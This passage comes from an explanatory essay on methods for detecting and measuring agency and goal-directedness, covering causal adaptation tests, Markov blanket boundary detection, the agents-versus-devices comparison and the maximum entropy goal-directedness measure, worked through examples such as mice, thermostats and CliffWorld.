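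A third possibility is that many bakers each charge a fixed price. Those who earn least close down, and those who earn most open new shops. No baker adapts, but the mix of prices changes in the same way as the mix of fur, and the test finds a decision with business survival as its utility. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes both markets and evolution as backstops for other kinds of optimisation.

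These three markets might produce the same record of prices. Anyone who says that "the market" wants to clear, or to make a profit, is guessing which of the three produced it.

### Is natural selection an agent?

Some researchers would accept the test's classification of natural selection as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe a species growing warmer fur as adapting, but much more slowly than a person putting on a coat. When Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, a co-author of *Discovering Agents* replied that human reflexes depend on the conditions in which humans evolved, and called the reflex "an agentic decision by evolution". Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. If so, a test that found no agent in natural selection would miss the source of that goal-directedness.

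Others would say the verdict shows the test is wrong, because nothing in natural selection represents reproduction as a goal. Biologists often find it useful to treat a cactus as an agent that grows spines as a survival strategy. Wilson reports that Okasha considers this well-grounded but thinks treating selection itself as an agent often goes too far. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, notes that biologists who treat things "as if" they were agents do not typically mean the evolutionary process.

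It is awkward to reject the verdict on the grounds that natural selection does not represent a goal, since that may also rule out the mouse as an agent. But the mouse at least registers whether it got the cheese, while nothing in natural selection registers the result. Animals that leave more offspring become more common.

A better reason for doubt is that selection may have no single goal. Okasha argues that an agent needs unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Wilson discusses plants in which genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, cause male sterility. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed and not the pollen, so such a gene can spread by stopping pollen production if that leaves more resources for seeds, even at the expense of the plant's other genes. If an experimenter ran the adaptation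 test on male sterility, the utility would be the number of copies of the mitochondrial gene. For leaf shape, it would more likely be the number of offspring the plant produces through both seeds and pollen. The test would correctly show that each trait responds to its own effects on reproduction, but it would be a mistake to attribute all the traits to one agent with a single goal.

### Soap films and thrown balls

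Physicists can express many laws as minimisation. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape with less area than any slightly different shape. A thrown ball follows a path that minimises a quantity called the action, which is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the flight. (Strictly, small changes to the path need only make almost no difference to the action.) Hardly anyone would call the film or the ball an agent, but the film is an optimising system by Flint's definition, because it springs back after someone blows on it. The ball is not, because a knock sends it along a different path.

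The adaptation test can still go wrong on simple physics. Suppose a careless modeller describes the ball in the bowl with two variables, its position and its height above the floor. The modeller treats the ball's resting place as its policy and the shape of the bowl as the mechanism for height. Reshaping the bowl changes where the ball comes to rest, so there is an arrow between the mechanisms. Height has no effects in this model, so the arrow meets the first condition for a terminal edge. To stop position from affecting height, the experimenter replaces the bowl with a flat tray. Raising or lowering the tray doesn't change where the ball rests, so the arrow also meets the second condition and is terminal. The test therefore wrongly identifies the ball as an agent that cares about its height.

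The mistake is in the choice of variables, because the ball responds to the slope beneath it, not to its height. Suppose the bowl stands on a lift that slowly rises as the ball approaches the middle, until the middle is higher than the place where the ball started. The ball still rolls to the middle. If the modeller makes the shape of the bowl a separate object-level variable, Algorithm 1 will hold it fixed while testing height. The ball's position then no longer responds to height, so the algorithm no longer identifies an agent. The only remaining rule is that balls roll downhill, which is the same for every bowl.

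No such lift exists for the soap film, since nobody can change a film's area without changing its shape. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that, along with their mechanisms, someone could both measure and set. The variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Area fails this requirement because the shape determines it. Ånestrand similarly notes that it makes no sense to intervene on the mechanism of a utility that the modeller has constructed from other variables.

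The action fails for the same reason. The forces on the ball and the action of its path express the same law, so nobody can change how the action depends on the path without changing the forces. Someone who only imagined the experiment might picture the ball minimising the new action and wrongly conclude that it is an agent.

To reject cases like these, the test must require an outcome that an experimenter can change independently of the behaviour that leads to it, and a response that depends on that outcome. The modeller must also treat a law of physics as a fixed rule rather than a settled policy. Natural selection can't be rejected on the same grounds, because a breeder can choose which animals have offspring regardless of how their fur benefits them, and the fur of later generations will change as a result.

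## How variables, boundaries and makers change the verdict

The ball in the bowl looked like an agent because a careless modeller had chosen bad variables. Careful modellers can also disagree, because they may choose different variables. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable is a decision, a utility or a chance variable depends on which other variables are in the model.

### The thermometer

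They illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. In the causal model, an arrow runs from the blueprint to the thermometer, and another from the thermometer to whether the reading is correct.

Suppose a modeller includes all three variables. The designer draws a different blueprint if customers switch to another temperature scale or if the workshop starts interpreting blueprints by a different convention, so the blueprint's mechanism responds to the other two mechanisms. Its response to the scale is terminal, because correctness has no further effects in the model, and a designer whose blueprints the workshop ignored would have no reason to redraw them. Its response to the workshop's convention is not terminal, because it stops once correctness no longer depends on the thermometer.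 Algorithm 2 labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility.

If the modeller leaves the blueprint out of the graph, a change of scale still results in a different thermometer, but the arrow now leads into the thermometer's mechanism. That mechanism now represents the kind of thermometer the workshop produces, rather than how the workshop turns a blueprint into an instrument, and the thermometer becomes the decision.

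If the modeller instead leaves out correctness, the designer still responds to the workshop's convention. The thermometer now has no effects in the model to cut off, so the arrow representing that response becomes terminal and the thermometer is classified as a utility.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
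| Thermometer and correctness | | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | |

When a model omits a utility, the utility's direct causes are generally labelled as utilities instead, and when it omits a decision, the decision's direct effects are labelled as decisions. Kenton and colleagues find all three graphs reasonable, since people do say that a designer chose a blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer. Calling the thermometer a utility is fair if "utility" means only that nothing further in the model explains the designer's response. It would be wrong as a claim about what the designer ultimately wants, because a designer who valued thermometers for their own sake would keep adapting to the workshop's convention even if nobody needed a correct reading, and this designer would not.

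All three graphs contain an agent, but a modeller can easily draw a graph of the same thermometer that doesn't. Suppose the modeller starts with the finished thermometer on a wall, and includes the air temperature, the height of the liquid and the correctness of the reading. If everyone switches to another scale, the reading becomes wrong, but the designer can no longer change the thermometer. No mechanism responds to any other, so the method finds no agent.

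### Which variables are mechanisms?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that calling a variable a mechanism can determine whether the method finds an agent in the mouse's situation. Unlike leaving out the blueprint, this labelling removes nothing from the model.

In that paper's version of the example, the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, runs one way, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The cheese's location influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine the outcome. If this is an ordinary causal model with no mechanism variables, it has no terminal edges, so the method returns no agent.

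A modeller could instead label the position of the cheese as the mechanism of the outcome, because it determines which move succeeds, and the mouse's tendency to go left or right as the mechanism of its move. With these labels, the arrow from the cheese to the mouse connects two mechanisms, and the method can find an agent even though the cheese and the mouse are unchanged.

Even specialists can draw a misleading diagram by mislabelling a variable. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied learning agents whose actions a human may override, and drew the agent's policy as if it were an ordinary variable. Their diagram had an arrow from the possibly overridden action to the policy, which could suggest that the agent knows before acting whether the human will override it. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, redrew the diagram so that the agent sees only the state of the world when it acts, while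 its policy adapts to how overriding works in general.

When trials are repeated, we can label the variables that change from trial to trial as object-level and those that persist as mechanisms. We could apply this rule to two mice that can see the cheese, one that learns from experience and one that runs towards cheese by reflex.

If the cheese changes sides at random from trial to trial, its side is an object-level variable, and both mice start with the policy of running towards the cheese. To test for agency, the experimenter has to make a lasting change, such as rigging the floor so that a mouse gets cheese only by running away from it. After enough trials, the learner runs away from the cheese, while the reflex mouse still runs towards it.

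If the experimenter instead leaves the cheese on the right for hundreds of trials and then on the left for hundreds more, the cheese's side becomes a mechanism, and both mice adapt to it. But if a coin toss decides where each mouse ends up, only the reflex mouse is sure to keep following the cheese, much as the clockwork mouse followed its dial. The reflex mouse's arrow is therefore not terminal, so both experiments classify the learner as an agent and the reflex mouse as a non-agent.

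The rule answers the objection fairly well in this case. The labels follow from how long the experimenter leaves a variable alone, and no agent appeared in the model without mechanisms because it omitted the lasting rules that a mouse could adapt to. Someone still has to decide how long a trial is, and a government doesn't have natural trials as a mouse in a laboratory does. Including a week of learning in a single trial can make an agent disappear, as the trial-and-error controller showed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids mechanism variables, but acknowledges that its measure also depends heavily on the choice of variables.

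### Devices and their makers

The finished thermostat failed the adaptation test when someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

"Discovering Agents" reaches a similar conclusion about trained policies. Suppose developers train a robot to turn right for a reward, freeze its policy and then move the reward to the left. The robot keeps turning right. If the developers had retrained it after moving the reward, it would have learned to turn left. The training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy generally is not.

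Kenton and colleagues admit that considering how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but argue that people who want to detect goal-directed behaviour often need a notion of agency that includes this process. The comparison with the rock supports them. Neither the rock nor the frozen policy adapts, so a test of the finished objects alone would put them in the same class. But training selected the policy for its effects, whereas the rock fits the pipe by accident, so there is good reason to expect the policy, unlike the rock, to have other features that help it earn the reward.

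The obvious objection is that people ordinarily think of agents as physical systems that one can point to and perhaps switch off. "The thermostat together with its designers" is spread across an office, a factory and a living room, and some of the designers may have died before the thermostat was first used.

Including the makers also makes the test too easy to pass. A hammer passes when its makers are included, because they would have shaped it differently if nails worked differently. A bottle cap passes too, and so does the rock if a plumber chose it. In each case the method correctly detects people but reveals very little about the object.

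The objection is weaker for machine learning. Whether a given training process adapts to a given outcome is an open question that developers can answer by training new copies with the reward in a different place. The process may also still be running. If a company retrains its recommender every night on that day's clicks, the recommender and its training form a physical system that adapts now, much as a mouse does. In contrast, the designers of an old thermostat have moved on to other work, so their willingness to adapt doesn't affect the installed device.

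If developers have permanently frozen a policy, including its training in the causal model explains where the policy came from but doesn't show that it will pursue the same outcome when circumstances change. For example, the robot turns right even when the reward is on the left.

### Frozen networks that learn in context

Freezing a network fixes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but its behaviour can still change. For example, a frozen language model can use information from earlier in a conversation to act differently later.

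Suppose developers train a network on thousands of games with two levers. In each game one lever pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better lever varies from game to game. The network's input includes its earlier choices and their results. The developers freeze the weights and give the network a new game. It tries both levers and soon settles on the better one.

The verdict depends on what counts as a trial:

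- **A whole game.** The policy is the rule by which the network turns its record of choices and results into its next choice. Swapping the levers changes the record but not the rule. The method finds no agent.
- **A single pull.** The policy is the choice on which the network settles. Swapping the levers changes that choice. If the experimenter then makes the payout independent of the choice, and the network stops responding to changes in the payout rule, the arrow is terminal and the method finds an agent.

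Counting single pulls seems as legitimate as counting single runs across the ice. The mouse may also have a fixed way of learning, but its policy changes as it learns. Many language models, like people, also adapt when someone simply tells them that their actions have new consequences. If a user explains that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, a capable model will generally stop using it to make copies.

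The network could still be an agent during a game or conversation even if it loses what it has learned when that ends. A person with severe amnesia may also forget an experiment soon after leaving the room, but few people would conclude that the person was not an agent during it. A better reason for caution about calling the network an agent is that it may adapt only to changes like those in its training. It might cope easily with swapped levers but fail completely if a lever had to be pulled twice, so finding that it adapts to one change establishes little about the others.

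Whether a system has frozen weights does not determine whether it is an agent. The robot that keeps turning right and the network that finds the better lever both have frozen weights, but only the network changes its choices when they would lead to different results.

### Finding boundaries in data

In the methods described so far, the modeller decides where a system ends and its surroundings begin. Another line of research tries to find boundaries in data by looking for Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that once someone knows the blanket, the outside provides no further information about the inside. If Z is the inside, B the blanket and S the outside, then

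P(Z, S | B) = P(Z | B) × P(S | B)

For a thermostat, the inside might be the state of its circuit, the outside might be the room, and the blanket might be the sensor's readings and the signals to the heater. Someone with a full record of those readings and signals would learn nothing more about the circuit by observing the room.

Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a property of graphs. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, distinguishes this mathematical idea from neuroscientist Karl Friston's interpretation, which treats a blanket as the physical boundary of an autonomous system. Friston's interpretation is part of the free energy principle, which holds, roughly, that a system that maintains such a boundary can be described as if it were predicting its sensory inputs and keeping surprise low.

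However, Beck and Ramstead (2025) point out in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. To narrow the candidates, earlier researchers required the blanket and its contents to consist of the same elements over time. This rules out flames and organisms, since matter passes through them, but allows any stretch of a fuse to count as an object. Beck and Ramstead drop the requirement and prefer the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

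For a single object, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Record the behaviour of many small elements over time.
2. Assume that a few hidden variables summarise the outside, the boundary and the inside, with no direct influence between the outside and the inside.
3. Label each element at each moment as outside, boundary or inside. An element can move between the outside and the inside only by becoming part of the boundary first.
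4. Estimate the labels from the hidden variables and the hidden variables from the labels, then update the rules by which both change. Repeat this until the estimates settle.
5. Run the whole procedure at least ten times and keep the result with the best score, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulations, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball striking one end makes the ball at the other end swing out. The algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the outside, with a boundary that existed only briefly during collisions. Its next most common labelling made the still balls the boundary between an object at one end and the outside at the other. People also see the cradle both ways, as one pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls.

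In a simulation of a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object, with a boundary at its front and back, and the object vanished when the flame went out. A few runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but scored worse. A third simulation followed a point that circles one centre for a while and then crosses to another. The algorithm labelled the point as the object near one centre, as the outside near the other, and as the boundary in between. In the last simulation, particles formed something resembling a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five, including two forms of the membrane and two of the nucleus.

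### Why a boundary is not a goal

The algorithm divides Newton's cradle into an object and its surroundings, although nobody would call the cradle an agent. Beck and Ramstead state that a blanket indicates a possible division into two interacting parts "and nothing else".

Their mathematics gives a further reason not to infer a goal from a boundary. An analyst can use the statistics of a blanket to work out how the inside responds to its inputs, which amounts to a policy, but the same statistics also yield a "policy" for the outside. A room responds to a heater about as reliably as the thermostat responds to the room, so the analyst could call either the room or the thermostat the agent. The algorithm also works only from recordings. It never changes the consequences of an action, so it can't distinguish the learning mouse from the reflex mouse if both have only ever run towards cheese. It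 could still be useful for proposing a boundary to use in an adaptation test.

Others doubt that blankets can be used to find boundaries at all. As Beck and Ramstead describe the dispute, Bruineberg and colleagues argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that identifying a blanket in real data depends on substantial modelling decisions, and that many interesting systems appear to have many blankets. Other critics said the approach could not handle things that exchange matter with their surroundings, such as flames and organisms.

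Beck and Ramstead reply that the critics' objections mostly concern static blankets. The burning fuse shows that an algorithm can follow a boundary that moves through matter, at least in a simulation. Some defenders of the free energy principle have also redefined blankets in terms of a system's whole history, so they no longer have to assume the system has reached a steady state.

The reply to Bruineberg and colleagues is less complete. Beck and Ramstead use simplicity to choose among the many blankets, and acknowledge that this goes outside the free energy principle. Their use of simplicity also depends on other choices, such as what to measure and how many objects to allow. They claim only that the resulting labels are useful for prediction and data compression, not that the objects have any metaphysical significance. Even prediction is an aim for later versions, since they say the present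 algorithm divides systems sensibly but cannot be relied on to predict them.

Possati deliberately uses the modeller's choices to influence the result. He adds functional requirements, such as a comfortable outer temperature, to Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, which then searches for a boundary that fits both the data and the requirements. In ordinary design, by contrast, someone first decides to make a cup and then adjusts its dimensions.

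In one experiment, Possati simulated a cup as 30 points with almost identical measurements, so the data gave no reason to prefer one boundary over another. The algorithm chose a boundary of six points in all five runs when given the requirements for an espresso cup, and three points in all five when given those for a travel mug. In another experiment, Possati raised the desired outer temperature in steps from 25 °C to 80 °C. The boundary contained two points at every step up to 76 °C, and 11 at 80 °C. The simulated surface was at about 83 °C, so adding points to the boundary helped to meet the requirement only when the target was close to that temperature.

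Possati concludes that requirements can determine what kind of thing an object is. The experiments, which Possati describes as an illustration of the theory and not an empirical validation, support the more modest conclusion that the designer's aims determine where the boundary is when the data are not enough to locate it. The cup has no aims of its own. Possati calls it inert because it has a blanket but no states through which it acts, and says that the model of its behavior belongs to the designer.

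### Is the choice of frame arbitrary?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the argument from boundaries to agency as a whole. It starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' (2009) definition of an agent, which has four conditions, and argues that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine.

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person |
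| It is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° and so seems to want 20° |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A policy that varies with the situation but never changes as a rule |

The thermometer supports the argument about causal variables, and the lever-pulling network supports the one about adaptation. The argument about goals is strongest when an observer can only watch. Any behaviour maximises a constant utility function, so the observer can't identify a system's goal from its behaviour alone. Interventions help, as the paper briefly acknowledges. If someone reverses the heater and the broken thermostat's output stays the same, there is little reason to say that its goal is a particular temperature.

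The four arguments also don't establish that agency itself depends on the frame. Each condition of agency might hold for a rock in some frame without all four holding in the same frame. Similarly, when a train passes a platform, the train is at rest in a passenger's frame and the platform is at rest in the frame of someone standing on it, but there is no frame in which both are at rest. To show that agency depends on the frame, one has to find a system that meets all four conditions in one reasonable frame and not in another. The network is a good candidate for such a system, but the rock probably isn't.

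*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* repeatedly calls the choice of frame arbitrary. But it leaves open which principles should guide that choice, and suggests that one might choose a frame for how well it predicts or explains. If some frames predict much better than others, the choice between them is not arbitrary.

Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables already excludes some bad frames, namely the descriptions that would make a soap film or a thrown ball look like an agent. They add that the possible values of each variable should cover every case without overlapping. Many different frames for the same system can still meet these requirements.

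The purpose of the inquiry can narrow the choice of frame further. A householder who wants to know what the thermostat will do if an electrician miswires the heater should leave the designers out, because they will not be there to help. A historian who wants to know why thermostats have dials should include them. The two would give opposite answers about whether the thermostat is an agent, and both could be right. Once they agree on a frame, though, the answer is largely settled. If they exclude the designers, the finished thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a heater that cools.

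Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Physicists can convert a speed measured from a platform into one measured from a moving train. Researchers have no general method for converting a verdict about agency from one choice of variables, boundary and timescale to another. The closest may be the work of Jørgensen and colleagues on when a model with one agent faithfully summarises a model with several. It covers changes in the level of detail, but not all of these other changes.

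## Treating agency as the better prediction of behaviour

If better predictions can make one frame better than another, they might also settle whether a system is an agent. Two groups of researchers have turned this idea, which they take from Dennett's intentional stance, into a calculation. Both methods compare a prediction that assumes the system has a goal with one that doesn't, and neither requires anyone to label variables as mechanisms. Most of their false positives arise because they score only what the system does under the observed conditions.

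### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. A device description gives the system's response to each input, while an agent description gives a goal and the observer works out which actions would serve it.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. Newton's laws directly predict that it follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent. Described as a device, it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves fairly well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

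An observer rarely knows which device or which goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over many. If x is what the system observed and y is what it did, the devices jointly give its behaviour the probability

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

where d(y | x) is the probability according to one device and w_d is that device's weight, meaning how plausible it was beforehand. A similar sum over goals gives M_g. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

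P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, its move depends on the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and its last move (four kinds), which gives 24 contexts and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. Move probabilities are learned separately for each context. Every move starts with a probability of 1/4, and after three identical moves in a context, the probability of that move there is (3 + 1)/(3 + 4), or 4/7. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes a best move with probability 1 − ε. The calculation averages over the four balloons and possible values of ε.

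The results are negative log likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path under a hypothesis. Lower is better, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
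| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Set off for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight route to the balloon, the agent hypothesis is about 940 times as likely as the device hypothesis. It is also more likely for the roundabout route, because the blue balloon is hard to reach without aiming for it.

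Some verdicts depend on which agents the researchers thought to include. The agent hypothesis scores 30.30 on the run with a switch when agents can change goals. With fixed goals it scores 92.14, and the device hypothesis would have scored better. The researchers also left "stay away from walls" off the list of goals, so the wall-follower could not count as an agent with that goal.

On the random path, assigning equal probability to all four moves at every step would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. The method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two answers. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) cautions that all these tests took place in small gridworlds.

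### Objections to the comparison

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that the comparison may miss a real agent when a system has few possible behaviours. The mouse on the ice, for example, makes a single choice between left and right. "It goes right" is already about as short as a description can be, so adding a goal can't shorten it.

The other objection is that the method considers only what a system does, so it may mistake an accident for a purpose. Kenton and colleagues give the example of the rock in the pipe, but the method might well not class the rock as an agent, because "it stays the same size" is a very short device description. Their point is stronger when the behaviour is complicated. A wind-up toy might have a row of pegs that control its turns, and by luck the pegs might steer it through the walls to the magenta balloon. It would leave the same path as a triangle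 that was looking for the balloon, so the method would give it the same odds of being an agent.

The methods disagree about whether AlphaGo's network is an agent. If the organisers of a match announced that the lower score now wins, the frozen network would still play for the higher one, so it is not an agent by the adaptation test. The comparison of descriptions favours calling the network an agent. The agent description is clearly more useful for predicting its next move under the usual rules, but would predict the wrong moves under the new ones.

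Choosing the weights is also difficult. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each device a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. But some devices contain a general planner that can take any goal as data, so an agent's description as a device is never much longer than its description as an agent, and the two can be hard to tell apart. If the weights also penalise slow programs, the opposite error can occur. The penalty doesn't count the agent hypothesis's planning time, and Orseau and colleagues warn that then "everything may look like an agent". Their remedy is to count the length of each goal twice. They have to adjust the weights by hand because some goal always fits the behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that any deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment.

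Such choices can easily change whether a system is classed as an agent, as a thermostat shows. (The figures are calculated here from the published formulas.) Suppose a room is too cold at 10 readings and too warm at another 10, and the thermostat responds correctly to all 20. The gridworld's device hypothesis estimates separate error rates for cold and warmth, so it gives the record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. An agent hypothesis with the single goal of reaching the set temperature estimates only one error rate and gives a probability of 1/21. The record therefore favours classing the thermostat as an agent by almost six to one.

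If the device hypothesis consists of the four possible fixed rules, each with a weight of 1/4 and no allowance for errors, the record has a probability of 1/4 under that hypothesis, because one rule fits it perfectly. The odds are then about five to one that the thermostat is a device.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the comparison between agents and devices with a single number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

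The measure has to cover imperfect agents as well as those that always take the best action. For each achievable level of average utility, it therefore uses the most random policy that achieves that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it pursues that goal.

For a single decision, let U(d) be the average utility of action d. The randomness of a policy π is its entropy, −Σ π(d) ln π(d). To find the most random policy with an average utility of u, one maximises the entropy while keeping Σ π(d)U(d) equal to u and Σ π(d) equal to 1. At the maximum, every action satisfies

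−ln π(d) − 1 + βU(d) + λ = 0

where the constants β and λ enforce the two conditions. So ln π(d) is βU(d) plus a constant, which means that

π_β(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′))

with the sum taken over all the available actions d′. The number β expresses how reliably the system pursues the utility. When β is 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. A negative β favours bad actions.

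MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best, and subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess among the n available actions:

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(D) − ln(1/n)]

E is the average over what the system actually does. If the system observes something before it acts, the predicted probabilities also depend on that observation.

The worked example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is the mouse that can see its cheese, which is on the left or the right with equal probability. This mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If q is the predicted probability that it heads for the cheese, then q = exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)), and the score to maximise is

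0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q) + ln 2

The maximum is at q = 0.8, where β is ln 2 and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that runs at random scores 0.

These numbers measure evidence. At 0.19 per run, ten typical runs of the 80% mouse make the cheese-seeking model about seven times as likely as random movement. A mouse that heads away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because assuming it avoids cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. The researchers mention that one could give such a policy a negative score, but keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

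When a system makes a series of decisions, the algorithm for calculating MEG works backwards from the last one to find the predicted policy for a given β. It then raises β if the real system earns more utility than the predicted policy, lowers it if the real system earns less, and repeats this until the two utilities match. The algorithm has to run different policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough to calculate MEG.

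### What the measure guarantees

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves three properties that any such measure should probably have.

Multiplying a utility by a nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the MEG score unchanged. This isn't true of a simpler approach that puts the utility straight into the formula with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that always heads for the cheese, that approach gives an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities, to 2 for getting the cheese and −2 for missing it, raises this to −0.018, even though the mouse behaves the same way. MEG halves β to compensate, so its score stays the same.

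The score ranges from 0, for random behaviour, to an upper limit equal to the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. Because this limit rises with the number of decisions and options, scores from problems of different sizes are not directly comparable.

**A system that cannot affect the utility scores 0.** Every policy then achieves the same utility, and the most random policy that does so is the uniform one, so the prediction is never better than chance.

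This third property answers some objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. One is that if a grid contains no cheese, a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally, so a behavioural measure will find it directed at cheese. MEG gives that mouse a score of 0. The paper replies that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. They are indeed equally directed, but a score of 0 means they aren't directed at all, so this isn't a false positive. In another objection, the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The paper doubts whether the theorem covers this case, because a modeller could still draw an arrow from the mouse's move to where it ends up. The theorem isn't needed here, because the score is 0 by definition if both moves have the same utility.

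A researcher who doesn't know the utility can take the highest score over a class of utilities, such as all those that depend on a chosen target variable. By a further theorem, if some variables block every causal path from a decision to a later outcome, the decision scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. The mouse on the ice therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese, whereas Kenton and colleagues' terminal-edge test identifies the position as only a means. MEG can't make that distinction, but the theorem is useful in practice because a system directed at an outcome next week must already show some sign of this in what it brings about tomorrow.

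### The CliffWorld experiments

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the goal square in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. It gets 10 points for being on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

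The researchers scored every policy twice. The known-utility score measured how well the environment's own reward predicted the policy. For the unknown-utility score, a small neural network assigned a utility to each square, and the algorithm adjusted the network to maximise the score.

In one experiment they took the best policy and left a proportion ε of its moves to chance.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
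|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes random, as they should. The known-utility score falls surprisingly fast, though. It is 37.8 for the best policy, but only 2.4 when one move in ten is random. A likely reason is that the formula expects costly mistakes to be rarer than cheap ones, whereas these policies blunder beside the cliff as often as anywhere else. A low score can therefore reflect an unexpected kind of clumsiness and not the lack of a goal. (For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to allow for this by comparing performance with what full use of the model's capabilities would achieve, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026)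 adds tests of internal states.)

In the other experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, along both the top row and the last column. They worked out a new policy each time so that the policy was always the best one.

| Length of goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
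| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal grows, the known-utility score drops by about half, apart from a small rise at the end. Many policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it. The unknown-utility score stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path just as well, and few other policies would do well under that utility.

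(If the network can represent the true reward, the unknown-utility score should never be below the known-utility one. It is lower in the first row because the algorithm can settle on a utility that isn't the best available, so it finds only a lower bound.)

The last row contains a small false positive. The policy was the best one for a goal region four squares long, but it scores 35.4 for a narrower goal and only 18.9 for its actual reward. Anyone who inferred the goal from the higher score would conclude that the goal was only the nearest squares. They could discover the mistake by walling off those squares and recomputing the best policy, which would then go to the other squares in the region.

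### Goals that fit too easily

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges a more drastic false positive. Any deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions if the class of utilities is broad enough. A utility function can assign 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which makes the policy the only optimal one, whether the system is a chess player or a clock. The researchers therefore think that measuring how directed a language model is at the text it produces would reveal little.

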